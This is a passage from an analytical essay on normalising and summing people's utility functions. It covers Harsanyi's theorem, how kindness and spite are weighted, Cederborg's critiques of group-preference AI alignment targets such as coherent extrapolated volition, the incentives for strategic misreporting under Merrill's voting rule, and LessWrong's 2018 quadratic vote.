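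In her 1996 reply to Hausman, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub takes him to argue that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare preferences, that this rule is unfair, and that a conception of well-being is untenable if it permits no ethically acceptable comparison between people. Weintraub thinks his arguments for the first claim fail, and that the last claim, if correct, would also undermine other plausible conceptions of what is good for people.

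The existence of several normalisations weakens Hausman's argument less than the footnote suggests. It shows that the zero-one rule isn't the only formula that treats everyone's function alike, but not that any of these formulas measures how strongly one person feels compared with another. When the formulas give different answers about whether Ursula cares more than Victor, the two people's choices between gambles can't show which formula is right. The charge of unfairness also applies to equal variance, because Lena does no better under it than under equal range.

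Choices also do not show how well off a person is. *Two Platitudes about Interpersonal Comparisons* separates comparisons of levels, such as whether Ursula is as well off with the pool as Victor is, from comparisons of differences, such as whether the library would improve her life by as much as the pool would improve his. Variance normalisation allows only comparisons of differences, so it cannot account for a person already being in misery. If "desperate" means badly off rather than having a lot at stake, desperation has no effect on the result even before the rescaling.

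### Does the sum measure anyone's welfare?

The doubts so far concern the unit of each person's utility function, but Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the function measures welfare at all. Harsanyi's theorem shows that society must add up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, with some set of weights. Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should maximise the sum of welfare. Sen objected, in a passage that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

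For example, Ines and Jonas would each get 0 units of well-being from no grant, 5 from a small one and 10 from a large one. Ines is cautious, so she is indifferent between a small grant for certain and an 80% chance of a large one. Jonas is indifferent when the chance is 50%. If utility is defined by preferences between gambles, their utilities are therefore 0, 0.8 and 1 for Ines and 0, 0.5 and 1 for Jonas.

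A council can afford one large grant and one small one for Ines and Jonas. It rescales their utilities over the nine ways of giving each of them no grant, a small one or a large one. The standard deviations are 0.432 for Ines and 0.408 for Jonas. Giving Jonas the large grant scores 1.85 + 2.45 = 4.30, and giving it to Ines scores 2.31 + 1.22 = 3.54 (both sums use unrounded figures). Jonas gets the large grant because Ines dislikes risk, even though the choice involves no risk and total well-being is 15 either way.

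Weymark argued more generally that the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions concern only which gambles a person prefers. Her expected utilities represent those preferences, but so do any other numbers that rank the gambles in the same order, such as the squares of those utilities if they are all positive. Nobody has to use the version that makes society's formula a simple sum, so the fact that it is a sum in that version has no ethical significance on its own.

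Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by adding the independent measure of well-being that Sen asked for. They imagine an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by the total of people's well-being, however she measures it. They assume that she can extend this ranking to gambles while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that the utilities representing each person's preferences over gambles must match that person's well-being as she measures it, except for the choice of zero and unit.

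Ines's case shows what the proof relies on. In terms of well-being, it makes no difference whether Ines gets the large grant and Jonas the small one, or the reverse. If there is only one grant, a small one, it makes no difference who receives it. Suppose the utilitarian gives weight a to Ines's gamble utilities and b to Jonas's. The first judgement requires 0.8a + b = a + 0.5b, or 0.5b = 0.2a. The second requires 0.8a = 0.5b. No positive weights satisfy both. Either Ines's attitude to gambles reflects her well-being after all, or the utilitarian cannot respect everyone's preferences over gambles while maximising an expected value herself.

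Someone who thinks caution is distinct from welfare can accept the proof and reject the assumption. Fleurbaey and Mongin consider this a serious reply, but add that anyone who makes it concedes their main point, that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism. In any case, the reply settles only the shape of each person's function, not its unit, so a council that accepts it still doesn't know how much to count Lena.

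In his earlier paper, Mongin concluded that only a normative claim can connect these utilities with the intensity of preferences. The connection does not follow logically, and he judged that the experimental evidence mostly counts against the idea that these utilities match the differences in preference people report by other means.

Karni and Weymark (2024) make such a claim openly in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure the strength of a person's preference by the equivalent change in the probability of getting their best outcome instead of their worst. On this measure, Ursula's preference for the pool over the bare plot has strength 1/3, the probability at her indifference point. Karni and Weymark then require society to be indifferent between two outcomes whenever two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Together with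 Harsanyi's conditions, this requirement implies relative utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of utilities scaled from zero to one.

They acknowledge that their measure treats people as having the same capacity for well-being even if people's capacities differ. They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the assumption of equal capacity rests on ethical principle, not scientific demonstration. They admit that if there were an objective measure of well-being, their sum would not in general track it, but they argue that a sum that did might lack moral appeal because it would respond to people's differing capacities.

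This is a candid version of the second aim, and Lena is the obvious case against it. The requirement about equal disagreements also establishes less than it seems to, because it doesn't settle when two disagreements are equal. If we measured strength in standard deviations, the same requirement would lead by the same proof to variance normalisation. On the zero-one measure, a resident who wants only the sundial and one who likes half of the hundred uses have equally strong preferences. Measured in standard deviations, the first resident's preference is five times as strong.

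### Comparisons in the eye of the observer

Another reply to Sen and Weymark is to infer the comparisons from the choices of whoever decides for the group. Suppose a councillor is indifferent between raising Ursula's chance of her favourite option by 10 percentage points, at the expense of her worst, and raising Victor's chance of his by 20, at the expense of his worst. The councillor then counts one point for Ursula as much as two for Victor. Karni and Weymark attribute this approach to the economist Ken Binmore. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) work out when a planner's preferences reveal such rates of exchange for every pair of people.

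The councillor's rates are real, but they have two possible explanations. She may believe that the outcome matters twice as much to Ursula, or she may think it matters equally to both but favour Ursula. Karni and Weymark point out that the weights depend on which utility numbers represent each person, so choosing a particular set needs further argument.

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that this ambiguity arises only with adding. A councillor who cares only about whoever is worse off favours Ursula until Ursula catches up with Victor, then switches to him. The point where the councillor switches reveals when she considers the two equally well off. A councillor who only adds trades one person's utility for the other's at a constant rate and never switches. Mononen proves that, if the possible outcomes are varied enough, observers can separate the weights from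 the utilities in every mixture of these two attitudes except pure adding, which is the rule that most needs a comparison between people.

In any case, a council that has yet to choose a rule cannot use this approach to decide what to think about Ursula and Victor, because it only describes what the councillors already think.

### Happiness and the difference between say and welfare

These difficulties arise when utility means preference. Utility once meant happiness, and many people find it odd to deny that we can compare one person's happiness with another's. A man under torture is suffering more than a man watching a good television series is enjoying himself, and we can judge that without asking either about gambles. Health economists routinely add up quality-adjusted life years, which treats a year in good health as worth the same to everyone.

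The nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit for such comparisons. As Karni and Weymark describe it, he took the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice and counted it equally for everybody. On this measure, Lena could have more at stake than her neighbours because she would notice more steps between the worse outcome and the better one. This raises a fairness problem, since a person who notices finer differences would pass through more steps between the same two states. It is also impossible to look into another person's mind to check the count. Both are problems with measuring a quantity, whereas on the preference view it is unclear whether there is any quantity to measure.

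If Lena really has ten times as much at stake as a neighbour, three ideals that all sound like equality imply different amounts of influence for her. Under equal say, she has the same influence as a neighbour. Under equal concern for welfare, each unit of benefit counts the same whoever receives it, so she has ten times as much influence. Under the third ideal, everyone should benefit equally from taking part, so she should change results a tenth as often as a neighbour, because she gains ten times as much each time she does.

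Variance normalisation gives Lena an equal say. The voting argument for it equalises people's gains in standard deviations, but this does not benefit them equally, because a standard deviation is worth ten times as much to Lena. Variance normalisation also maximises total welfare if everyone's welfare really has the same variance, but then the rescaling has to describe accurately how people's stakes compare.

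## What happens when people's preferences are about one another?

A sum of utilities can measure total welfare only if each person's utility function describes her own welfare. But most people also have preferences about other people's lives. A parent wants a child to do well, a donor wants clean water for strangers, and some people want a rival to fail. Variance normalisation treats these preferences like any others, so a person's preferences about herself and about others share one fixed amount of variance.

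### Kindness and spite

Suppose two neighbours, Alice and Ben, must choose together from a long list of options. Let a be how good an option is for Alice's own life, and b how good it is for Ben's. Across the options, a and b each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, so options that are better for Alice don't tend to be better or worse for Ben. Alice cares only about herself, so her utility function is a.

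If Ben also cares only about himself, the sum is a + b. If he cares equally about both of them, his function is a + b, which has a variance of 2. Dividing it by √2 and adding Alice's function gives 1.71a + 0.71b. If he wants Alice to do badly as much as he wants to do well himself, his function is b − a, which also has a variance of 2, and the sum is 0.29a + 0.71b.

| What Ben cares about | His rescaled function | Weight on Alice's interests | Weight on Ben's interests |
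|---|---|---|---|
| Only himself | b | 1 | 1 |
| Both of them equally | (a + b)/√2 | 1.71 | 0.71 |
| Himself and harm to Alice | (b − a)/√2 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Only harm to Alice | −a | 0 | 0 |

Ben's interests count for 41% as much as Alice's when he is kind and 2.4 times as much when he is spiteful. In the last row, his rescaled utilities cancel hers, so every option gets the same total.

Part of this imbalance comes from adding the functions, not from rescaling them. If a and b were already on a common scale and we added the functions without rescaling, the total would be 2a + b with a kind Ben and b alone with a spiteful Ben. So rescaling puts a kind Ben at somewhat more of a disadvantage, but it also gives Alice some protection from spite. Spite increases the weight of Ben's interests only relative to Alice's. If a third neighbour cares only about herself, her interests get a weight of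 1 and Ben's get 0.71, whether he is kind or spiteful.

The reward for spite is larger when people's interests overlap, as they do over clean air or safe streets. When two people benefit from mostly the same things, the difference in how well they do varies little from option to option, so rescaling magnifies a preference about that difference. Suppose the correlation between a and b is 0.5. The variance of b − a is then 1, so rescaling doesn't change it, and the sum is a + (b − a) = b. Ben gets the outcome he would get if only his interests counted. With a correlation of 0.9, the sum is 2.24b − 1.24a, which counts Alice's interests against her.

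A person who cares equally about everyone doesn't get the equal weighting he wants. Ben's ideal is a + b, and he would get that if he cared only about himself. In a town of a hundred people with uncorrelated interests, suppose 99 care only about themselves and one cares equally about everybody. His own interests get a weight of 0.1 and each other person's get 1.1. His interests therefore count for an eleventh as much as anyone else's, which gives him a reason to hide his concern for others or to lose it.

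The weight on Alice's interests also depends on how many enemies she has. Two people like the spiteful Ben reduce it to 1 − 2 × 0.71 ≈ −0.41, so harming her increases the sum. If her enemies care about harming her only a tenth as much as they care about themselves, eleven of them are enough to make her weight negative. Friends raise her weight in the same way, but her own utility function never contributes more than 1 to it.

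### Functions that refer to each other

If Alice cares about Ben, she may care about how his own life goes, or about how satisfied he is overall, including with what happens to people he loves or hates. *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* (Fels and Zeckhauser, 2008) describes the first kind of concern as the traditional model of altruism and calls the second total altruism.

The choice between them can decide how a town treats someone else. Suppose Carol cares only about her own interests, c, which are uncorrelated with a and b. Ben cares equally about himself and about harm to Carol, so his rescaled function is (b − c)/√2. Alice cares as much about Ben as about herself and is indifferent to Carol. If Alice cares about Ben's own life, her rescaled function is (a + b)/√2, and Carol's interests get a weight of 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 in the sum. If she cares about Ben's overall satisfaction,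 measured by his rescaled function, her rescaled function is 0.71a + 0.5b − 0.5c. Carol's weight is then 1 − 0.71 − 0.5 = −0.21, so other things equal, the town favours options that hurt Carol, because Alice's concern for Ben's satisfaction adds weight to his wish to see Carol harmed.

To get that result, we had to rescale Ben's function before Alice's, because hers refers to his. If Ben also cares about Alice's overall satisfaction, neither function can be rescaled until the other has been.

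It helps to set the rescaling aside at first. Let u be Alice's overall utility and v Ben's, and suppose she gives his a weight of s and he gives hers a weight of t:

u = a + s·v, v = b + t·u.

Substituting one equation into the other gives

u = (a + s·b)/(1 − s·t), v = (b + t·a)/(1 − s·t).

If s and t are both 1/2, then u = 1.33a + 0.67b, which is reasonable. If both are 1, the equations become u − v = a and v − u = b, which have no solution unless b = −a. If both are 2, the formula gives u = −(a + 2b)/3, so two people who adore each other prefer whatever is worse for both. If two lovers care only about each other's satisfaction, the equations reduce to u = v, which holds for any function they share.

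None of these cases can arise if the weights that each person gives to other people's utilities add up to less than 1, ignoring minus signs. The equations then have exactly one solution, however many people there are. Alice's pleasure at Ben's pleasure at her pleasure adds less with each round, so the series converges.

But "half as much weight" means nothing until Ben's utility has a unit. If the weights apply to rescaled utilities, the equations become

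u = (a + s·v)/σ(a + s·v), v = (b + t·u)/σ(b + t·u),

where σ stands for the standard deviation. The divisors now depend on the answer. A solution still exists if each person's weights total less than 1, because the divisors then cannot reach zero, and it is certain to be the only one if they total less than 1/2. With s and t both 1/2, Alice's function comes out as 0.93a + 0.37b. Solving the unscaled equations first and rescaling afterwards gives 0.89a + 0.45b instead, so the order of the two steps affects how much of Alice's influence goes to Ben.

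### Leaving out antisocial preferences

Harsanyi's theorem is the usual argument for adding utilities, but in his 1977 version of utilitarianism he corrected people's preferences for factual errors and left out antisocial ones.

Correcting errors would remove some hatred, but not all of it. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets but could be talked out of it by a long conversation about what revenge does to civilisations. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi counts a preference as mistaken if the person would not hold it after making full use of all the relevant information. But Ben could know everything about Alice and still enjoy her misfortunes, so a separate rule has to deal with his malice.

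Suppose the council deletes the spiteful part of Ben's function before rescaling. This leaves b, so his interests and Alice's count equally. (Deleting it after rescaling leaves 0.71b, which penalizes Ben for his malice.) But if the council deletes only antisocial preferences and Ben is kind instead, his interests still get a weight of 0.71 against 1.71 for Alice's, so he does worse than if he were malicious.

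To treat them alike, the council would have to delete everything people want for others, good or bad. The kind Ben would welcome this, because it produces the a + b he wanted. But it would be worse for those with no utility function in the sum, such as animals. Arbital suggests that animal-rights activists need not fear coherent extrapolated volition, because a small group that strongly opposes cruelty should outweigh a majority that gains little from it. Animals would lose that protection if the council deleted the activists' concern for them.

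Harsanyi also insists that altruistic desires are genuine. Parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness rather than their own pleasure. So if the council deletes altruism, it discards part of what people want, and rescaling then distorts the rest. Suppose a woman has devoted her life to famine relief and has almost no wishes for herself except a faint preference for tea over coffee. After deleting her altruism, the council would scale up that preference until it counted as much as everything another person wants for themselves.

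Exclusion is still neutral between persons in the sense that the same rule applies to everybody, but anyone whose wishes the council rejects no longer has an equal say. The council also has to know people's motives, which their utility functions don't contain. If Ben's function is −a, he may hate Alice, or he may live next door and lose sleep whenever she gets what she wants. He may also think that she deserves punishment, and regard that as justice, not malice.

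Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, objected to another of Harsanyi's exclusions, that of choices people make rashly or in great excitement. Heath thought it made the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to freedom. The objection about freedom is weaker against excluding malice, since Ben's preferences about his own life still count. But a council that chose variance normalisation because it is neutral between kinds of preference will find the charge of inconsistency harder to answer. If the council may ignore malicious preferences because of their aim, it needs a reason to count Bob's demand for a sundial.

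### Who decides what the group wants for you?

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that no such repair is enough, because the problem comes from asking what a group wants. He considers Steve, who has no special influence over a powerful AI that takes its goal from billions of people. A clever AI would find ways around most constraints, so Steve's fate depends on its goals concerning him. Those goals come from everyone, and Steve's influence on them is negligible. Cederborg concludes that Steve has no reason to expect help rather than harm, and that a safe design must give each person meaningful influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts.

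He then argues that no AI that does what a group wants can give each person meaningful influence over its preferences about them. In his example, Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to go on liking it, while everyone else wants him to stop liking it. They all feel equally strongly and agree about everything else. The AI can change Dave without side effects, and nobody, including Dave, has any wider view about autonomy or obeying the group. An AI that leaves Dave alone isn't doing what the group wants, and one that changes him hasn't given him meaningful influence. VarAI would change him, because billions of people want the change and only he opposes it.

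The example shows that the two aims conflict, but it is less clear whether Steve should expect harm, because that depends on how other people feel about him. If a thousand neighbours each give Alice's interests a hundredth of the weight they give their own, the total weight on her interests rises from 1 to about 11. If they each give that weight to harming her instead, the total falls to about −9. Widespread mild goodwill would therefore protect most people well. But Alice's own utility function contributes only 1 in either case, so, as Cederborg says, an unpopular person can do little about how she is treated.

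Cederborg compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. A man who wants to be uploaded to a computer may want his cells dead, and this doesn't mean anyone has misread his wishes. The analogy is imperfect because a man's wishes need not depend on what his cells want, whereas on the conditions in *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, the AI must prefer A to B whenever every person does. This guarantee offers little protection in practice because, as Cederborg points out, any action in a large population, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone.

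Letting everyone decide their own private affairs can conflict with respecting unanimous preferences. Sen proved in 1970 that no rule can do both for every possible set of preferences, even if only two people get to decide one choice each. The conflict arises when people care about each other's private choices.

### Threats and sums

Bargaining creates a different danger, because it can favour people who want to hurt others. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed basing an AI's goal on what humanity would want on reflection, which requires some way of settling disagreements. According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Arbital's entry adopted a method in 2016 that Nick Bostrom had suggested in 2009 for resolving uncertainty between moral theories. Delegates for each person negotiate in a parliament, on the assumption that a randomly chosen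 delegate will become dictator if they fail to agree. Cederborg noticed that this gives an advantage to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt others, because the other delegates will make concessions to avoid the risk that his delegate is chosen. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and an ordinary person values heaven at 1, getting nothing at 0 and hell at −100. The random draw is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to her, so she would rather let the 1% have all the resources in return for leaving her unharmed. In a note dated 2023 on Arbital, Yudkowsky agreed with Cederborg and said this was more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

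This flaw arises in bargaining but not in sums of utilities, which involve no fallback and no concessions. A worse threat gives the person making it more power in the parliament, whereas in a sum it gives more weight to the victims' interest in avoiding the harm. This is because a more severe harm widens the gap in the victims' utility functions between suffering it and escaping it.

Cederborg argues that removing the random draw from the parliament doesn't solve the problem, because any solid majority could then do as it liked. If 51% of people mildly preferred to hurt the other 49% as much as possible, they would get their way. Broad variance normalisation would usually prevent this, because the majority's mild preference takes up little of their budget, while the minority's preference not to be hurt takes up much of theirs. Narrow normalisation over that one yes-or-no decision would not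 prevent it, because it amounts to a majority vote.

Sums are vulnerable to hatred in another way. Suppose eight billion people care only about themselves, and their interests are uncorrelated. The total of their interests then has a standard deviation of about 89,000. Someone who wants humanity as a whole to fare as badly as possible has minus that total as his utility function. After rescaling, it subtracts 1/89,000 from the weight on each person's interests. About 90,000 people like him would push every weight below zero, and VarAI would set out to make everyone miserable. Each person who wants humanity as a whole to fare well cancels one of them. Shared interests also help a great deal. If the correlation between any two people's interests is 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 800 million, and it takes about 800 million haters to do the same damage. Yudkowsky's 1%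 would be 80 million people, which is far more than enough if interests are uncorrelated but a tenth of the number needed if the correlation is 0.01.

### Would anyone build such an AI?

Advocates of coherent extrapolated volition give some support to the objection that developers would rather build an AI that follows instructions. Arbital calls coherent extrapolated volition far too challenging for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that carries out limited tasks.

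That order of events also fits Cederborg's reply that such an AI might only be the first step. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives a reason why the limited AI couldn't choose the rule for its designers. People disagree about how to settle disagreements, so until someone picks a way of combining their wishes, there is no fact about what humanity wants for the AI to discover. He adds that finding faults in bad proposals reduces the risk even if nobody has a good one. The parliamentary version supports this, since Yudkowsky's note came seven years after the entry that proposed it, even though one line of arithmetic is enough to show the flaw.

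## Can people gain by misreporting or changing what they want?

Every calculation so far has used people's true utility functions. But a council has to ask residents what they want, and residents may lie to get a better result. One attraction of variance normalisation is that, under some conditions, they can't gain by lying. The proof of this requires more than the condition usually stated, which is that everyone has the same beliefs about which outcomes are likely.

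### When honesty is the best policy

Suppose a resident's true utility function is u and she reports a function r. The council divides r by its standard deviation and adds the result, z, to the other residents' total. As in the voting argument, her report matters only if two options are nearly tied in that total. If every pair is equally likely to be the close contest, the chance that she changes the winner from y to x is proportional to z(x) − z(y), and the change is worth u(x) − u(y) to her. Adding up over all pairs,

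expected gain ∝ Σ (z(x) − z(y)) × (u(x) − u(y)).

This sum is proportional to the covariance of z and u, which is the average product of their differences from their means. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the covariance of two functions is at most the product of their standard deviations. It reaches that limit only if one function is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The standard deviation of z is always 1 and that of u is fixed, so she does best by reporting her true utilities, in whatever unit she likes. With any other report, her gain is the gain from honest reporting multiplied by the correlation between her report and her true utilities.

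Samuel Merrill III published the rule as a voting system in 1988, before the philosophical debate about it began. Accurate Democracy's *Standard-Score Voting System* reproduces the passage. Voters rate each candidate from 0 to 100, and the counters rescale the ratings so that each voter's have the same variance, then add them. In Merrill's example, a voter values four candidates at 100, 70, 50 and 0, and every pair of candidates is equally likely to be tied. The table gives her expected gain in units that can be compared only within a column.

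| Ballot | Adding plain ratings | Adding rescaled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 70, 50, 0 (honest) | 3,533 | 97.1 |
| 100, 100, 0, 0 (extreme) | 4,000 | 80.0 |

The extreme ballot helps her more than the honest one if the counters add plain ratings, but less if they rescale first, because rescaling divides each ballot by its standard deviation, which is 50 for the extreme ballot and 36.4 for the honest one. The extreme ballot's correlation with her true utilities is 0.82, so she loses 18% of what the honest ballot would gain her. Merrill notes that Coleman derived an equivalent rule in 1982 by looking for a way of counting votes under which voters do best by voting in line with their utilities.

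### Why range normalisation rewards exaggeration

Under range normalisation, a voter can rate each option anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. In a large electorate, her expected gain changes linearly with each rating, so her best rating for each option is 0 or 1. If all pairs of options are equally likely to tie, she does best by giving 1 to every option she likes more than her average for all the options, and 0 to the rest. Other beliefs about ties can change which options should get a 1 rather than a 0.

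If everyone votes like this, the method becomes approval voting, in which voters approve or reject each option and the option with the most approvals wins. A resident who finds the pool nearly as good as the library must then give the pool either full support or none.

Merrill found his rule by thinking about this geometrically. With three options, the permitted range ballots form a cube, and the point furthest in a given direction is almost always a corner. Every point on a sphere is the furthest in its own direction, so if ballots must lie on a sphere, voters have a reason to use all of its points. Fixing the variance of everyone's ballot has this effect.

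### Front-runners

The proof fails when some contests are more likely than others. Suppose Tessa's true utilities are 1 for the library, 0.8 for the pool and 0 for the bare plot, and she knows that the bare plot cannot win. If she reports honestly, her standard deviation is 0.432 and the library leads the pool by 0.46 after rescaling. If she instead reports 1 for the library, 0 for the pool and 0.5 for the bare plot, her standard deviation is 0.408 and the library leads the pool by 2.45. Misreporting therefore gives her over five times as much influence on the choice between the library and the pool.

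In general, if t(x, y) is the relative chance that x and y are nearly tied, the best report is

r(x) = Σ t(x, y) × (u(x) − u(y)),

where the sum covers all the other options y. If the chances are all equal, this gives her true utilities apart from the zero and the unit. If only the library and the pool can tie, it gives Tessa's lie.

Merrill acknowledges that the best ballot may not be exactly proportional to a voter's utilities when some ties are more likely than others. Tessa's case is worse than that suggests, because her best report puts the bare plot above the pool, even though she prefers the pool. Suppose she thinks the bare plot is as likely to tie with the library as with the pool. She should reverse the bare plot and the pool if she thinks each of those ties is less than about a thirteenth as likely as a tie between the library and the pool.

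If many people vote this way, they can all end up with what they least want. Suppose 51 residents have Tessa's preferences, 49 have the same preferences with the pool and the library swapped, and two care only about keeping the plot bare. If everyone is honest, the library beats the pool by 68.5 to 67.6 and the bare plot gets −136. But suppose the first hundred are sure the bare plot can't win, and each rates it halfway between the other two. Their support for the library and the pool nearly cancels out, leaving the library with 1.0 and the pool with −3.9. The bare plot gets 2.8 from its two supporters and wins.

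Range normalisation avoids this outcome. Each of the hundred would give 1 to their favourite and 0 to the other two, since rating the bare plot higher would gain them nothing. The library would win by 51 to 49, with 2 for the bare plot. Under variance normalisation, they rate the bare plot higher because putting it far from the middle would leave less variance for the main contest.

If the hundred residents foresaw the result, they would treat the bare plot as a serious contender and rate it low again. So each resident's best report depends on what she expects the others to report.

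### Whose beliefs have to agree?

The council could try to restore honesty by changing the measure over options, which sets the weight each option gets in the variance. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument works as before if every resident believes that the chance of a tie between two options is proportional to the product of the two options' weights. So residents must share the same beliefs about ties, those beliefs must have this product form, and the council must choose weights that match them.

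*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours the fundamental prior, which is not a measure of this kind because it ignores opinion polls, while residents who have read the polls will use them. The council may need a single set of probabilities to add up preferences, but adopting one doesn't stop residents from acting on their own forecasts.

Matching the measure to the polls would also give more influence to anyone who wants an unpopular option. If the council gave the bare plot a weight of 1%, a resident who cared only about keeping it bare would have a gap of 10.05.

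The voting theorist Jameson Quinn warned the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski against variance normalisation on these grounds. By Demski's account, Quinn said that in practice voters are far from sharing beliefs about the outcome, and that this rule encourages strategic voting that is particularly bad compared with what other normalisations encourage. Demski says he did not understand the full justification, but came away thinking that range normalisation was probably better in practice. It turns into approval voting when people are strategic, and he considers approval voting a pretty good system. The bare plot's win is one way to make sense of Quinn's warning.

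Quinn suggested 3-2-1 voting, in which voters rate each candidate good, OK or bad, but Demski doubts that it provides a theory of how to combine utility functions. He also notes that a voting method should ultimately be judged by how good its outcomes are for people, not by how well it resists lying.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that under every normalisation it considers, and under any that respects unanimous preferences without making someone a dictator, someone can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false utility function. This is compatible with the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, which shows only that lying brings no average gain to someone who has no idea which contest will be close. How a rule compares with others therefore depends on how often people know more than that, and on how much damage their lies do.

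### Lying together

People can also gain by coordinating their reports, even if they don't know which contests will be close. Dora cares only about the choice in a dry year, and Wes only about the choice in a wet year. Suppose they agree to pretend that they care equally about both. After rescaling, each report puts a weight of 0.71 on each choice, so each choice gets a total weight of 1.41 from the two of them, 41% more than the 1 it would get if they reported honestly.

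When a coalition trades votes under Merrill's system, its gain grows with the square root of the number of members. Accurate Democracy claims that such coalitions can game the system only a little, which may be true of small ones. But suppose a hundred residents have a hundred unrelated concerns, and each pretends to care equally about all of them. Each resident then gives each concern a weight of 0.1, so each concern gets a total weight of 100 × 0.1 = 10, while residents outside the coalition still have a weight of 1 each.

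Secrecy makes such a pact harder to keep. If a member breaks it and reports only her own concern, that concern gets a weight of 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, while the weight on each other member's concern falls to 9.9. The temptation is small, though, and a close-knit group might well resist it.

### Changing what you want

Cederborg's VarAI would know everyone's utility function, so nobody could deceive it. People could still gain by changing what they want. Under range normalisation, people have the most influence if they see every option as either perfect or worthless. Demski suggests that political outrage may be a real-life counterpart. Under variance normalisation, the best change depends on which contests between options are likely to be close.

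People can gain influence with the least sacrifice by learning not to mind outcomes that won't happen anyway. If Tessa could teach herself to value the bare plot at 0.6 instead of 0, the library's lead over the pool in her rescaled utilities would rise from 0.46 to 1.22. At 0.9, halfway between her values for the library and the pool, the lead would reach 2.45, as much as she could get by lying. She loses nothing by this change as long as the plot is never left bare.

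A more drastic change is to care about only one option. Suppose Faye ranks the town's hundred possible uses in equal steps, so the utility gap between her best and worst is 3.43. If she came to care only about her favourite, the gap between it and every other use would be 10.05. Judged by her old utilities, this change would leave her worse off if every pair of uses were equally likely to be in a close contest, because her new utilities have a correlation of only 0.17 with her old ones. But if she knew that the close contest would be between her favourite and one of the other uses, each equally likely, the change would multiply her expected gain by 4.4.

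Broad normalisation allows a similar trade between decisions. In the road example, Greta counted for about ten neighbours, enough to outweigh the three who wanted quiet at night. If one of the three stopped caring about the other 99 decisions, her standard deviation would fall from 0.5 to 0.05 and she would count for ten ordinary neighbours. The three would then outweigh Greta by 12 to 9.95, and the council would close the road. The neighbour who changed would lose her influence over the other decisions, but she might not miss it if her preferences rarely affected the outcome.

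Changing your preferences is riskier than lying about them. If the pool is built instead of the library, a liar can still enjoy it, but someone who has come to care only about the library cannot. She may also not want to change back, since she would judge that choice by her new preferences.

VarAI's designers could avoid rewarding such changes by using the preferences people had before anyone knew about the method. This would not reduce the influence of people who were already single-minded, and it would ignore every sincere change of mind since then.

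### LessWrong's quadratic vote

In January 2020, the online forum LessWrong used a close relative of variance normalisation to choose its best posts from 2018 for a book. *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* set out the plan. Each voter had 500 points to spend on votes for or against 75 posts. The first vote on a post used 1 point, the second used 2 and the nth used n, so n votes used n(n + 1)/2 points, or about half of n squared. Five votes for one post, eight for another and one for a third would use 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 points.

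A commenter explained why the cost of votes should be quadratic. A voter keeps buying votes on a post until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. If V votes cost V²/2, the next vote costs about V, so she buys votes in proportion to how much she values the post. If they cost V³/3, the next vote costs about V², so she buys votes in proportion to the square root of that value, which understates her strong preferences. For the same reason, honest reporting is the best strategy when the variance of reported utilities is fixed.

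It assumes that each extra vote is equally useful, which is doubtful when a book has limited space. If a post is sure to be included, its admirers do better to spend their points on other posts. The commenter worried that this would hurt the popular posts on "embedded agency". *Embedded Agents* came first, though it could still have received fewer votes than if its admirers had voted according to their true preferences.

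The budget also differed from a fixed variance because it counted votes from zero, not from each voter's mean. Only the posts' relative standing mattered, so voters could save points by lowering all their votes equally. A comment on *2018 Review*, the announcement of the results, gives an example in which casting n votes on a post takes n² points. Ten votes for each of five posts out of fifty use 500 points. Nine votes for each of the five and one against each of the other 45 use 405 + 45 = 450 points and have the same effect on the ranking. With the 50 points saved, the voter could make all her votes about 5% stronger.

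Another reader proposed capping the variance of each person's votes instead of the sum of their squares, which would subtract the mean automatically. Capping the sum of squares matches variance normalisation if the book can contain any selection of posts, because the variance of a voter's utility over all selections is then a quarter of the sum of her squared values for the posts. Capping the variance matches it if the book must contain a fixed number of posts, because the variance of her utility over selections is then proportional to the variance of her values. The organisers planned to fill a book of about 100,000 words, which is closer to fixing the number of posts.

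The reader added that the calculation might have to include neutral votes. Otherwise, someone who read only good posts and rated them all would push about half of them down. Accurate Democracy raises the same problem for systems in which readers rate comments.

Even with the cap, LessWrong's vote would differ from variance normalisation by letting people leave points unspent, as about ten voters did. Someone who cared little could therefore choose to have less influence, whereas variance normalisation scales everyone's preferences up to the same variance.

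Of the 430 people eligible, 59 voted. About 71% of their votes were neutral, and positive votes outnumbered negative ones by 4.8 to 1, so few people can have lowered all their votes to save points. One commenter admitted to subtracting two from each vote the system suggested, and doubted that anyone else had done so. Another noticed the trick but preferred to spend heavily on a few underrated posts as a signal to the editors. One voter spent 465 points on thirty votes against a single post. The organisers discarded the ballot of one voter who had spent 10,000 points.

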